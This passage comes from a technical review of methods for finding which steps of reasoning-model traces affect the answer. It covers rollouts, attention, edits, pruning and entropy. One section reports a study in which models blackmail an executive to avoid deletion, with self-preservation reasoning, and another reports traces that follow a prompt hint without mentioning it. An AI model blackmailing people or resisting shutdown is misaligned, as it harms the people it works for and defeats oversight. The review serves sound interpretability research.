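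Bogdan and colleagues therefore use a small embedding model to turn each sentence into a vector, and keep only the rollouts whose first sentence has a cosine similarity to the original sentence below 0.8, the median in their data. Counterfactual importance is the KL divergence computed from these rollouts. They write that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model keeps restating, but by the arithmetic above it underestimates it.

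If the model nearly always writes the same thing, the filter may leave fewer than ten rollouts, and the estimate becomes unstable. Sentences with different meanings can also have similar vectors. An embedding model may rate "5 × 4 = 20" and "5 × 4 = 25" as nearly identical, and the filter would then discard exactly the rollouts where the arithmetic changed.

### Plans and doubts score highest

GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight types. Computation made up 33%, recalled facts 20%, planning 16%, and uncertainty management (doubt and backtracking) 14%. Planning and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than recalled facts and computation. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same problems.

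Computation sentences matter most when the researcher instead stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. The model can use the result of a calculation immediately, while a plan helps only after the model has carried it out.

In one trace, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance that a rerun ends in the right answer falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal and counting the bits from there. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs 19 bits. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 misses this rise because the model hasn't converted anything yet. Once the plan is in place, the calculations follow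 almost automatically, so they have little counterfactual importance even if the model could not get to 19 without them.

Position may explain part of the ranking, because more of the solution is still undecided early on. Problem-setup sentences, which come at the start, score fairly high, and final-answer sentences, which come about 90% of the way through, score lowest. The similarity filter may also lower computation's score, for the reason given above. Sampling noise probably raises computation's score relative to planning and doubt. A KL divergence can't be negative, so noise inflates it on average, and inflates it more when fewer rollouts pass the filter. Fewer pass for computation than for planning or doubt.

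Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much one sentence raises the chance that a particular later sentence appears in roughly the same words. In one trace, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers 1 to 488. It counts 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it gets a difference of 89 instead of 90. Its next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", raises the chance of each of five later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points. The model rechecks its work repeatedly but still ends with a wrong answer, which shows that a sentence can steer much of the later text without improving the answer.

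### Two measures from attention

The other two measures in *Thought Anchors* are based on attention inside the network. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and distribute their attention over the earlier text differently. Bogdan and colleagues found heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and named them receiver heads. The first of these measures is how much attention a sentence gets through receiver heads from sentences well after it. For the second, they blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how much the probabilities of later tokens changed.

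| Comparison | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and rollouts | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Blocked attention and rollouts | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Receiver heads and blocked attention | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

These correlations concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer. The two that involve rollouts were positive in 18 and 19 of the 20 traces, so the agreement is real, but a correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial because rollouts are noisy and the measures capture partly different things. They may be right, but the correlations are too weak for anyone to use attention scores to find the sentences that rollouts would identify.

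Counterfactual importance and attention from receiver heads agree better by sentence type than for individual sentences. Planning and uncertainty management sentences also get the most attention from receiver heads, while computation sentences get little. Self-checking sentences are an exception, since they get a lot of attention but have fairly low counterfactual importance.

Bogdan and colleagues also switched off the 512 strongest receiver heads, out of 1,920 heads in all, and accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28%. When they instead switched off 512 other heads from the same layers, it fell to 37%. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than others, although this doesn't show that they matter because of the sentences they attend to.

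### Sentences that come back

After a sentence is replaced, the model may write it again later. The replacement will then seem to have no effect, even when the answer depends on what the sentence says. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied this in *Thought Branches* (2025), using a scenario where a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to delete the model. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models.

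They resampled from a chosen sentence and searched the new text for anything similar. If they found a match, they resampled again from there, and repeated this until no match appeared. They call the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. They then computed a stricter importance score from only the rollouts where nothing similar to the original sentence appeared at any later point.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type. Removing them barely changed the outcome (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Planning sentences were harder to remove and had larger effects. Ordinary counterfactual importance had barely differed between the types.

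The result for plans needs some caution because rollouts in which no plan to blackmail ever appears are, almost by definition, mostly rollouts without blackmail. In some of them the model may have taken another course for unrelated reasons, but under the stricter score that difference also counts as an effect of the missing sentence. The result for self-preservation is more secure, because selecting rollouts this way is more likely to create an effect than to hide one. Macar and colleagues add that self-preservation could still influence the model internally without appearing in the text.

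They also tested whether the source of a replacement matters, using inserted sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other traces changed the blackmail rate little, while sentences the model itself had produced at that point changed it much more, sometimes reducing it to zero. On MATH problems, by contrast, the model carried on as before after 32% of its own sentences but after only 9% of the handwritten ones.

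In another experiment relevant to filler, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for a job in information technology. They sampled only one rollout from each sentence, but across many traces, and averaged the effects of similar sentences. Sentences reminding the model that the question was only whether to interview made a yes more likely for all eight résumés, by 1 to 8 percentage points. "Okay, let's see" was among the strongest sentences for three résumés, with effects of −1.6, −1.2 and +2.0 points. But with one rollout per sentence, even 2,000 appearances of a phrase leave a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these three results are compatible with no effect. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

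### Finding real jumps among noisy values

Du and colleagues concentrated on telling real changes from sampling noise. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answer each problem ten times. They mostly switched off the models' thinking mode, which writes a long trace before the response. They split the responses at blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts at every step.

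At that sample size, comparing the rollouts just before and just after a step reliably detects only changes of about 28 points. Du and colleagues therefore pool rollouts across steps with a changepoint model, much as Bigelow and colleagues did across tokens. Where the value stays level, 25 steps supply 1,250 rollouts. The method goes like this:

1. A changepoint algorithm finds the levels and jumps that best fit the counts, with a penalty for each extra jump. Du and colleagues set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated flat traces show any jump.
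2. They keep a jump only if it exceeds 0.1 with a probability of at least 95%.
3. They also require the data to place the jump at one particular step, which they then call consequential.

Of 17,310 jumps, 7,563 passed, with a median size of about 31 points. To check them, Du and colleagues used half of the rollouts to select steps and the other half to test them. Between 97% and 99% of the selected steps passed again. When they instead selected steps by comparing each prefix with the next, only 10% to 36% passed again.

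In Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off. The share fell to about 0.5% with it on, largely because the traces are much longer. The counts work out to roughly 1.3 consequential steps per response without thinking and 0.8 with it, though the mix of problems was somewhat different.

These shares are probably too low. In simulations, the method found only about half of the 15-point jumps and three quarters of the 20-point jumps. It can't detect a change that reverses after one step, and Du and colleagues couldn't tie about a quarter of the sufficiently large jumps to a single step, so they discarded them. Gradual change can make the shares too high. When the simulated value climbed evenly over five steps, the method still labelled a single step as consequential 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that such climbs occur in a small minority of traces, but the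 estimate reaches 13% with thinking mode on.

One geometry trace contains two self-checks that read much alike. In the first, the model suggests that it may have made an error in the problem setup and decides to check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. In the second, 85 steps later, it suggests that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. That raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, because the model had indeed given a coordinate the wrong sign. The second check is more specific, and a careful reader might have preferred it for that reason. But nothing in its wording shows that point A was where the error lay. (Du and colleagues also tested whether other language models could pick out such steps from the text, with limited success.)

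Their results for types of step partly match those of *Thought Anchors*. In correct responses without thinking mode, uncertainty management and self-checking were most often consequential. With thinking mode on, uncertainty management and computation were, which seems to contradict *Thought Anchors*. This may be partly because the averages include grade-school problems from GSM8K, where computation ranked first. Uncertainty management ranked first on both sets of problems from AIME, a hard American math competition. A 1.7-billion-parameter model may also make arithmetic errors often enough that a correct calculation makes a difference. In wrong responses, the step that states the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that the model often makes up its answer at the end.

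### Likely to be right from the start

Du and colleagues also tracked the chance of a correct answer across each response. They call the chance at a step high if at least 32 of 50 rollouts are correct, which is enough to be confident that it is above one half. Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of responses with a high chance at every step, including the first, from 24% to 61%. Going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters without thinking mode raised it from 25% to 39%. Hardly any of the improvement came from responses that started badly and recovered.

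A rollout from the first step includes all the thinking that follows, so a high value there means that the model will probably get the problem right if it goes on to think. The model may still have all the work to do. The high values therefore don't establish Du and colleagues' conclusion that thinking mode and scale help because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The 61% may also be somewhat too high, since they left out traces of more than 600 steps, which probably belong to harder problems.

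A hint in the prompt can settle an answer more completely. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, 100 stories whose writers ask whether they behaved badly. Online readers had overwhelmingly decided that they had. A second version of each prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. This hint reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, and raised the share that agreed with the expert from 37% to 95%.

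Consequential steps became much rarer even in the 37 cases where the model had already given the expert's answer, so the difference doesn't come only from cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint apparently fixed the outcome before the trace began, and after that even the steps that mentioned the expert made no difference.

*Thought Branches* seems to report the opposite. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied more and more of the trace, and sampled 100 rollouts at each point. The share of rollouts ending in the hinted answer rose gradually over the trace, usually with no single large jump.

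Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt, where it could determine the answer at every step, so the trace had little to add. Macar and colleagues removed the hint, so any influence had to come through the text. Their result shows that the hint had slightly biased many sentences and made "Wait" 30% less common. A trace can therefore contain enough biased reasoning to mislead a model when the hint is absent from the prompt, but make little difference when it is present.

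### KL divergence or advantage?

Du and colleagues object to KL divergence because it doesn't show whether a step made the correct answer more or less likely. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 50%. A step that raises the correct one to 90% and a step that lowers it to 10% both have a KL divergence of 0.51, while their advantages are +0.4 and −0.4. KL divergence also increases when probability shifts between wrong answers. If the correct answer stays at 50% while two wrong answers go from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, the divergence is 0.42 and the advantage is zero.

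Whether the second property is a fault depends on what you want to find out. An advantage measured against the correct answer does not detect a step that moves the model from one wrong answer to another. An advantage measured against the model's own final answer detects it if that answer is one of the two. Advantage seems better for explaining how a model arrived at a particular answer, while KL divergence seems better for a first search for steps that changed anything.

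The two groups also differ in what they compare a step with. Advantage compares it with everything the model might have written, including the same step again, while counterfactual importance compares it only with different steps. A signed difference works with either comparison, so this choice is separate from the use of KL divergence. As with single tokens, dividing a step's advantage by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model writes that step, gives its difference from all other steps. In the invented example above, 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so the plan beats the alternatives by 50 percentage points. Du and colleagues did not test this version because it requires deciding which steps count as different, and a similarity threshold does this only roughly.

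### Answers with many routes

If a model can reach its answer in several ways, most steps will have small effects. A small effect may also mean that the answer is already settled and the rest of the trace doesn't affect it, or that the remaining work is essential but so reliable that the model completes it in every rollout, and rollouts give the same value in both cases.

Stopping the model early can separate the steps that change the answer from those that don't. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used the scores that a model gives to possible answers at the end of each step. In several families of reasoning models, the answer typically changed from a passing guess to a stable, confident choice, often within a single step and well before the trace ended. Later steps left its probability unchanged. Ending the trace once the answer had stabilized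 cut its length by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy, so the models mostly didn't need the text that was removed.

The problem of many routes also limits which cases researchers can study. If a model solves a problem every time, its value is 1 at every step and no step can have a positive advantage. That is why Bogdan and colleagues chose problems their model solved about half the time, and why Du and colleagues found fewer responses with consequential steps on easier benchmarks. Apart from the blackmail scenario, nearly all the rollout evidence on steps comes from models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. Larger models solve many of these problems reliably, so the same tests would find few consequential steps in their traces unless the problems were harder.

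Independent routes to the answer within one trace are harder still to handle. Suppose that a model solves a problem by algebra and then confirms the result by listing cases. Replacing either method leaves the answer unchanged because the other still produces it, so both score near zero, even if the model would fail if both were replaced. The stricter score from *Thought Branches* doesn't help, since it removes sentences that resemble the original and the two methods look nothing alike. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with such cases. One remedy is to remove steps in pairs, but a trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and running 100 rollouts for each would take about a million in total.

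## Cutting, deleting and altering parts of the trace

Researchers also edit a finished trace, give it back to the model and see whether the answer changes. This lets them test cases that rollouts can't, because rollouts only compare continuations that the model would write. For example, they can remove two independent methods from a trace at once, or insert a number that the model would almost never produce.

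They use four kinds of edit. The table shows each one applied to the pens problem, where the trace reads "Okay, let me think. 3 × 14 = 42. 42 − 5 = 37."

| Edit | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating | Stop after "3 × 14 = 42." and force an answer | Whether the text so far is enough |
| Deleting tokens | Remove "Okay, let me think." and keep the rest | Whether the rest is enough without them |
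| Altering a value | Change the first "42" to "52" and let the model continue | Whether the model calculates with the written number |
| Corrupting a step | Change every number in "42 − 5 = 37" | Whether the answer depends on the step as a whole |

Altering a value makes sense only if you also delete the text after it. If you change the first "42" to "52" but leave "42 − 5 = 37" later in the trace, the model can copy 37 from there, whether or not it normally uses the first number.

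### Truncation and inserted mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran two early tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter chat model to find out whether its reasoning was post hoc, meaning written after the answer was already settled. The traces were short by current standards, averaging four sentences.

The truncation test cut each trace after every sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer, and recorded how often it matched the answer after the complete trace. The test's score was the area above the curve of this share plotted against the fraction of the trace the model had received. The area is 0 if the answer never changes, and it grows the later the model settles on its final answer.

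In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake. The chat model then continued from the mistake to a new answer, and Lanham and colleagues computed the same area.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
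| MMLU (many fields) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. A trace can also change answers without improving them. LogiQA has the second-largest areas, but its accuracy rose by only one point, so the traces must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as they corrected.

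The areas for mistakes are larger in every row. This may be partly because the model resampled the rest of the trace after the mistake, and resampling sometimes changes the answer even without a mistake. Resampling after the original sentence would show how often that happens.

When an inserted mistake changes the answer, the new answer also doesn't always follow from the mistake. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. When the mistake changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model often picks the closest option when its result isn't listed, but the correct option, 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is.

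In the same study, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems, the answer changed less often when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A capable model can often predict the answer to an easy problem without writing a trace, so an edit that has no effect may only show that the problem was easy for that model.

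### Does a changed number carry through?

Lanham and colleagues counted any change of answer. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) used a stricter test in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, working out beforehand what the new answer should be.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to write out long multiplication. The model writes the digit and carry for each single-digit product, then a total for each line, and then adds up the lines. In problems multiplying two four-digit numbers, they changed one number in the trace to another of the same length, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. A trial succeeded if the final answer was exactly what long multiplication gives from the altered number. In one trace, they changed a carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the new carry implies.

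The model produced the predicted number in 7,383 of 9,999 trials. A model that was merely confused would hardly ever do this, so the later calculation used the altered numbers. Some of these successes are trivial because the altered number was the final result, which the model only had to copy.

Of the 2,616 failures, 1,291 were shortcuts. In 7967 × 1000, for example, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still wrote 7967000 as the total for the line. When multiplying a number by 1, the model apparently copies it instead of assembling the total from the digits above. The digits and carries in such lines don't affect the answer, even though they look like essential working.

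In another 767 failures the model added the lines wrongly, and in 496 a line's total conflicted with its digits. The model is almost always right on unedited traces, so the edit probably caused most of these errors too. The counts don't show whether the model returned to the original number or made some other error.

Zhu and colleagues also removed words such as "Calculate", "digit" and "carry" from the training traces and trained a model on what was left. The new model multiplied about as well as the original. They trained another model with a single vector in place of the written digit and carry of each product, and multiplication accuracy again hardly changed. For this task, the model needs the intermediate numbers but not the words around them, and the numbers don't have to appear as text. These experiments don't show whether the original model used the words, because each new model had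 learned to work without them.

Every number in long multiplication has a known role, so it is possible to predict exactly how altering one should change the later ones. In an ordinary trace, nobody can say for certain which later numbers should change.

### Deleting tokens with a learned scorer

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses which tokens to delete from ordinary prose using LLMLingua-2, a small model that scores each token's importance. LLMLingua-2's developers had GPT-4 label tokens as important or not, then trained the small model to predict each label from the words on both sides of the token. TokenSkip removes the lowest-scoring tokens from a model's correct traces until a chosen share remains, then fine-tunes the model on the shortened traces. A solution to a problem about ages shrinks to fragments such as "Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21".

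Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 86.2% on GSM8K with 213 tokens per trace. After training, it scored 82.5% with 150 tokens and 78.2% with 113. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct lost less than 0.4 points when its traces shrank from 313 tokens to 181.

Xia and colleagues compare this with capping the length of the output. A cap at half the usual length reduced Llama's accuracy on GSM8K to 7.0%. But a model that hits the cap often stops before it states an answer, so this result doesn't show that the scorer picks the right tokens. Lanham and colleagues, by contrast, asked for an answer after each cut. A fairer comparison for the scorer would be deleting the same number of tokens at random.

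Xia and colleagues also take the scores to mean that equations contribute more to the answer than connectives such as "so" and "since". But the scores only estimate which words GPT-4 would label important, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer had no training specific to mathematics.

### Greedy pruning

Singh and Hakkani-Tür let a reasoning model's own probabilities choose the tokens. Their algorithm, greedy pruning, is the one-by-one deletion behind the six-category comparison described earlier:

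1. Take a question, a complete trace that reaches the right answer, and the answer.
2. For each token still in the trace, remove it temporarily and compute the log-probability that the model gives to what is left.
3. Permanently delete the token whose removal leaves this log-probability highest.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the chosen share of the trace remains.

They tried two versions of the log-probability. Write Q for the question, R for the remaining tokens and A for the answer. The answer-only objective is

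log P(A | Q, R)

and the joint objective is

log P(R, A | Q) = log P(R | Q) + log P(A | Q, R)

A weakness of the answer-only objective is that a trace usually states its answer near the end. As long as the stated answer remains, the model can copy it, so deleting almost any other token barely changes the objective. The ranking of those other tokens then depends on tiny differences.

The joint objective also includes the probability of the trace. Deleting a token removes its own log-probability from the sum and changes those of the tokens after it. A token with a probability of 10% contributes −2.3, so deleting it raises the score unless the log-probabilities of the later tokens fall by more than 2.3 in total. Deleting a token can therefore lower the joint score even when the answer doesn't depend on that token.

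To test the choice of tokens, Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained weaker models on the shortened traces. Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B wrote and pruned the traces, and Llama-2-7B, which on its own solves 25% of GSM8K, learned from them. They compared greedy pruning with four other ways of choosing tokens:

- TokenSkip's scorer
- the attention that each token gets from later ones
- surprisal, which deletes the most predictable tokens first
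- random deletion

On GSM8K, student models trained on greedily pruned traces were the most accurate at every length tested. The results were similar on MATH and MMLU-Pro, and with Mistral-7B as the student.

The random baseline makes this much stronger evidence than TokenSkip's comparison with a cap. It still doesn't show that greedy pruning finds the tokens that determine the answer. A student learns to write the whole trace, so traces to which a language model assigns high probability may be easier to learn. The answer-only objective produced less accurate students, which fits both this explanation and the weakness described above.

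The method is slow because cutting a 250-token trace to 70% of its length takes 75 deletions and about 16,000 evaluations of the text. Singh and Hakkani-Tür needed about 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs to prune 8,000 such traces. They consider the method practical for traces of up to about 500 tokens, but traces from current reasoning models can be many times longer.

### Which tokens survive

Pruning under the joint objective removes pronouns and other referring words ("she", "it", "this") early and symbolic mathematics last. Both patterns appear whether Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B does the pruning.

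Under the answer-only objective, symbols and pronouns keep the same order, but the pattern is much weaker. All the categories move closer to the rate of random deletion, except grammatical filler, which was already near it. So a good part of the contrast between symbols and pronouns seems to come from how they affect the probability of the text, and less of it from whether the answer depends on them.

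Other scorers remove different tokens from the same kind of trace. TokenSkip's scorer deletes grammatical filler early and pronouns almost immediately, and it keeps symbols at roughly the same rate as names and arithmetic in words. Surprisal deletes symbols early. That makes sense, since the "42" after "3 × 14 =" is easy to predict. (Token entropy, which the next section covers, can also serve to choose what to cut.)

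Among the categories relevant here, TokenSkip's scorer and greedy pruning differ most on grammatical filler. The scorer ranks it as the most expendable category after pronouns, while greedy pruning ranks it as about average. The category combines articles and prepositions with punctuation, line breaks and other formatting tokens, so the comparison can't show how much any one of these matters. Formatting tokens are also split across two categories, because step numbers and list markers count as narration.

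### Corrupting a step in two contexts

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces the True-Thinking Score (TTS), designed partly to detect steps that back each other up, such as a self-check that repeats an earlier result.

One method treats each sentence as a step and adds a small random offset, between −3 and 3 but never 0, to the numbers in it. If a step has no numbers, the method removes it. It then forces an answer immediately after the step and records the probability of y\*, the answer the model gives after its full trace. It does this twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in all the earlier steps altered as well.

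Write C for the earlier steps, s for the step, and C′ and s′ for their corrupted versions. Leaving out the question, which never changes, the two effects are

N = P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)

S = P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

and the score is their average size:

TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N measures how necessary a step is when only that step is corrupted, and S measures how sufficient it is when the earlier steps are unreliable. The score ignores the sign, so a step that pushes the model away from y\* also counts as influential.

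In an example with invented numbers, the pens trace ends with "Check: 42 − 5 = 37." With the earlier lines intact, the model answers 37 with a probability of 0.99 after the correct check and 0.97 after a corrupted one, so N is 0.02. With the earlier lines damaged, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10, so S is 0.50. The score is 0.26, while necessity alone would make the check look nearly useless. Damaging all the earlier steps together takes only four measurements per step, far fewer than testing steps in pairs, but it doesn't show which earlier step was the backup.

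### How many steps are decorative?

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning the two effects average half a percentage point or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High-scoring steps are rare. In traces by the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen on AIME problems, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

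The rollout studies also found that many steps have little effect, but these percentages are probably too high, partly because forcing an answer favours computation over plans, as it did in *Thought Anchors*. Later steps do score higher on average.

A corrupted step can also be too obviously wrong to mislead the model. In one trace, Nemotron3-Nano checks that a trigonometric expression simplifies to cot x. The offsets turned squares into other powers, such as sin⁻¹ x and cos⁴ x, and made the check nonsense, although Zhao and colleagues say that their corrupted steps stay coherent. Corrupting this check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion in either context. A model that took the step into account and rejected it would give the same result as a model that ignored it.

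Finally, the question always stays intact, so a model that can solve the problem without the trace may still give y\* however badly the earlier steps are damaged.

Most of the decorative steps are calculations, which seems to conflict with the finding that greedy pruning removes symbols last. But Zhao and colleagues count nearly any low-scoring step with digits or operators as a calculation, unless it fits a more specific type such as verification, and mathematical traces are full of such steps. A number can also make the following text much easier to predict without being needed for the model's answer.

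Zhao and colleagues tested the scores by deleting steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and asking for an answer again. Accuracy mostly held up when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but it fell quickly as they removed the highest-scoring ones. Steps that state the result are likely to score high, which would explain part of the difference. Deleting the same number of steps at random would be a more demanding comparison.

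Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On MATH, its traces then averaged 488 tokens instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, though they describe it as 66%, which is about the share of tokens that remained.

### Making the model use or ignore a step

If a low score means that the model doesn't use a step, changing its internal state might make the model use it. Zhao and colleagues averaged the internal states at the ends of steps with scores of at least 0.9 and subtracted the corresponding average for steps with a score of 0. They then added the resulting vector to the internal state in one layer at every token of a chosen step, a technique called steering.

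In the engagement test, they added the vector in cases where a model had answered correctly despite a corrupted step. If the answer became wrong, the model had presumably started to use the corrupted step. In the disengagement test, they subtracted the vector in cases where the corrupted step had made the answer wrong, to see whether the model would now answer correctly. The table gives the share of answers that changed on MATH at the best layer, with a vector derived from other competition problems.

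| Model | Engagement, random vector | Engagement, steering vector | Disengagement, random vector | Disengagement, steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.0% | 49.8% | 30.2% | 69.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.0% | 14.0% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Nemotron | 21.5% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 56.3% |

Random vectors of the same length corrected 30% to 48% of the wrong answers, so disturbing a corrupted step in almost any way often stops it from causing a wrong answer. The engagement results are more impressive, especially for Qwen, but any wrong answer counted as a success. It would be better to check for the specific wrong answer that the corrupted step implies, as Zhu and colleagues did with their altered numbers.

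Zhao and colleagues then looked at cases where the model wrote a correct self-check that scored below 0.005, but followed errors in the earlier text and answered wrongly. Adding the vector to the self-check corrected about 51% of these answers at the best layer. The wording of the check did not change, so it had originally had no effect because of how the model processed it, not because information was missing.

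### When the edited text is unlike anything the model writes

The main objection to all these tests is that they give the model text it would rarely or never write. This can make a token's effect on the answer look larger or smaller than it is.

If accuracy drops after an edit, the edit may have confused the model. Deleting an equals sign leaves an odd string of numbers, which may do more harm than the loss of the sign. (Lanham and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the small drops they saw on some tasks after replacing whole traces with dots.) If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may have worked out the missing value again or noticed the mistake and corrected it, so it could still have relied on the original token in the unedited run. Fluent edits can also mislead. In *Thought Branches*, handwritten sentences often changed the outcome much less than sentences the model had produced.

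One way to tell whether an edit merely confused the model is to predict the exact answer the edit should produce. If a carry in a multiplication is altered and the model gives the product that the altered carry implies, confusion doesn't explain the result. This test only helps when the answer changes.

Greedy pruning handles redundant tokens differently, by measuring every remaining token again after each deletion. In the pens trace, either copy of "42" looks expendable while both are there, but deleting one may make the other essential. A ranking made once at the start would mark both for early deletion. Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested whether this matters by using rankings from different stages to predict which tokens the algorithm would delete next. Rankings from shortly before the deletions predicted them better than the ranking from the full trace, and the gap widened as pruning went on.

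A token's importance depends on what else is still in the trace. The check only compares the algorithm's earlier choices with its later ones, so it doesn't show that the choices are right. Deleting one token at a time can also miss tokens that are expendable only together. For example, removing only one of a pair of brackets leaves the text malformed, so both may survive.

The joint objective guards against unnatural text better than the answer-only one because it penalises deletions that make the remaining text improbable. Singh and Hakkani-Tür also had a language model grade 1,000 traces after greedy pruning had removed 30% of their tokens. The grader found minor damage, such as missing punctuation or small words, in 96.1% of the traces and severe damage in none. It judged the key quantities fully preserved in 94.5%. These grades show that the pruned traces are still readable, but readable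 text can be unusual for the model.

Training a student model on the edited traces makes the shortened style normal for that model. After training on traces cut to 70% of their length, a student's own traces on GSM8K were about 30% shorter, at 134 tokens instead of 189. However, the result then applies to the student, not to the model that wrote the original trace.

It is harder to rule out that the model recomputed a value that an edit removed. Damaging the earlier steps, as the True-Thinking Score does, blocks some of the ways a model could recover the value, and erasing internal states while leaving the text alone blocks others. A simpler check is to test the model with no trace. In the tests by Lanham and colleagues, the chat model got 96% of the ARC Easy questions right without one, so we learn almost nothing from an edit that had no effect there. On AQuA it got 28% right, not far above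 the 20% expected from guessing among five options. If an answer there stays the same after an edit, the model is much less likely to have solved the problem again from scratch, though it may still have recovered the answer from the rest of the trace.

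## Using the model's uncertainty as a signal

Rerunning a model takes many extra tokens, and editing a trace produces text the model wouldn't write. Token entropy avoids both problems because it only takes a sum over probabilities the model has already computed. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a training method that calculates entropy from the probabilities saved during sampling. It marks a fixed share of the tokens in each trace as high-entropy, for example the top 10%, so it still finds such tokens after training has made the model more confident overall.

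The uncertainty may concern only wording, as in the choice between "Okay", "So" and "First". High entropy doesn't even mean that the choice is close. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a position with one clear favourite and a long tail of unlikely alternatives has high entropy too. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 90% and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 10% equally. The entropy is

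0.9 × log₂(1 / 0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(10,000) ≈ 1.47 bits

which is more than the 1 bit of an even choice between two tokens.

### The 80/20 experiments

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for using entropy. They had Qwen3-8B solve the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in thinking mode and recorded the entropy of more than a million tokens. It was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 for only 20%. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual in such software, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of an even choice between two tokens. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar skew, in which the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to the total.

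When entropy is below 0.01, a single token has a probability of at least 99.8%. The size of a token's advantage can't exceed 1 − p, where p is its probability, so writing that token can't change the value by more than 0.2 percentage points. About half of the tokens in these traces fall below this threshold, so they were not decisive choices, except in the rare cases where the model drew an unlikely alternative. The answer may still depend on the content of those tokens.

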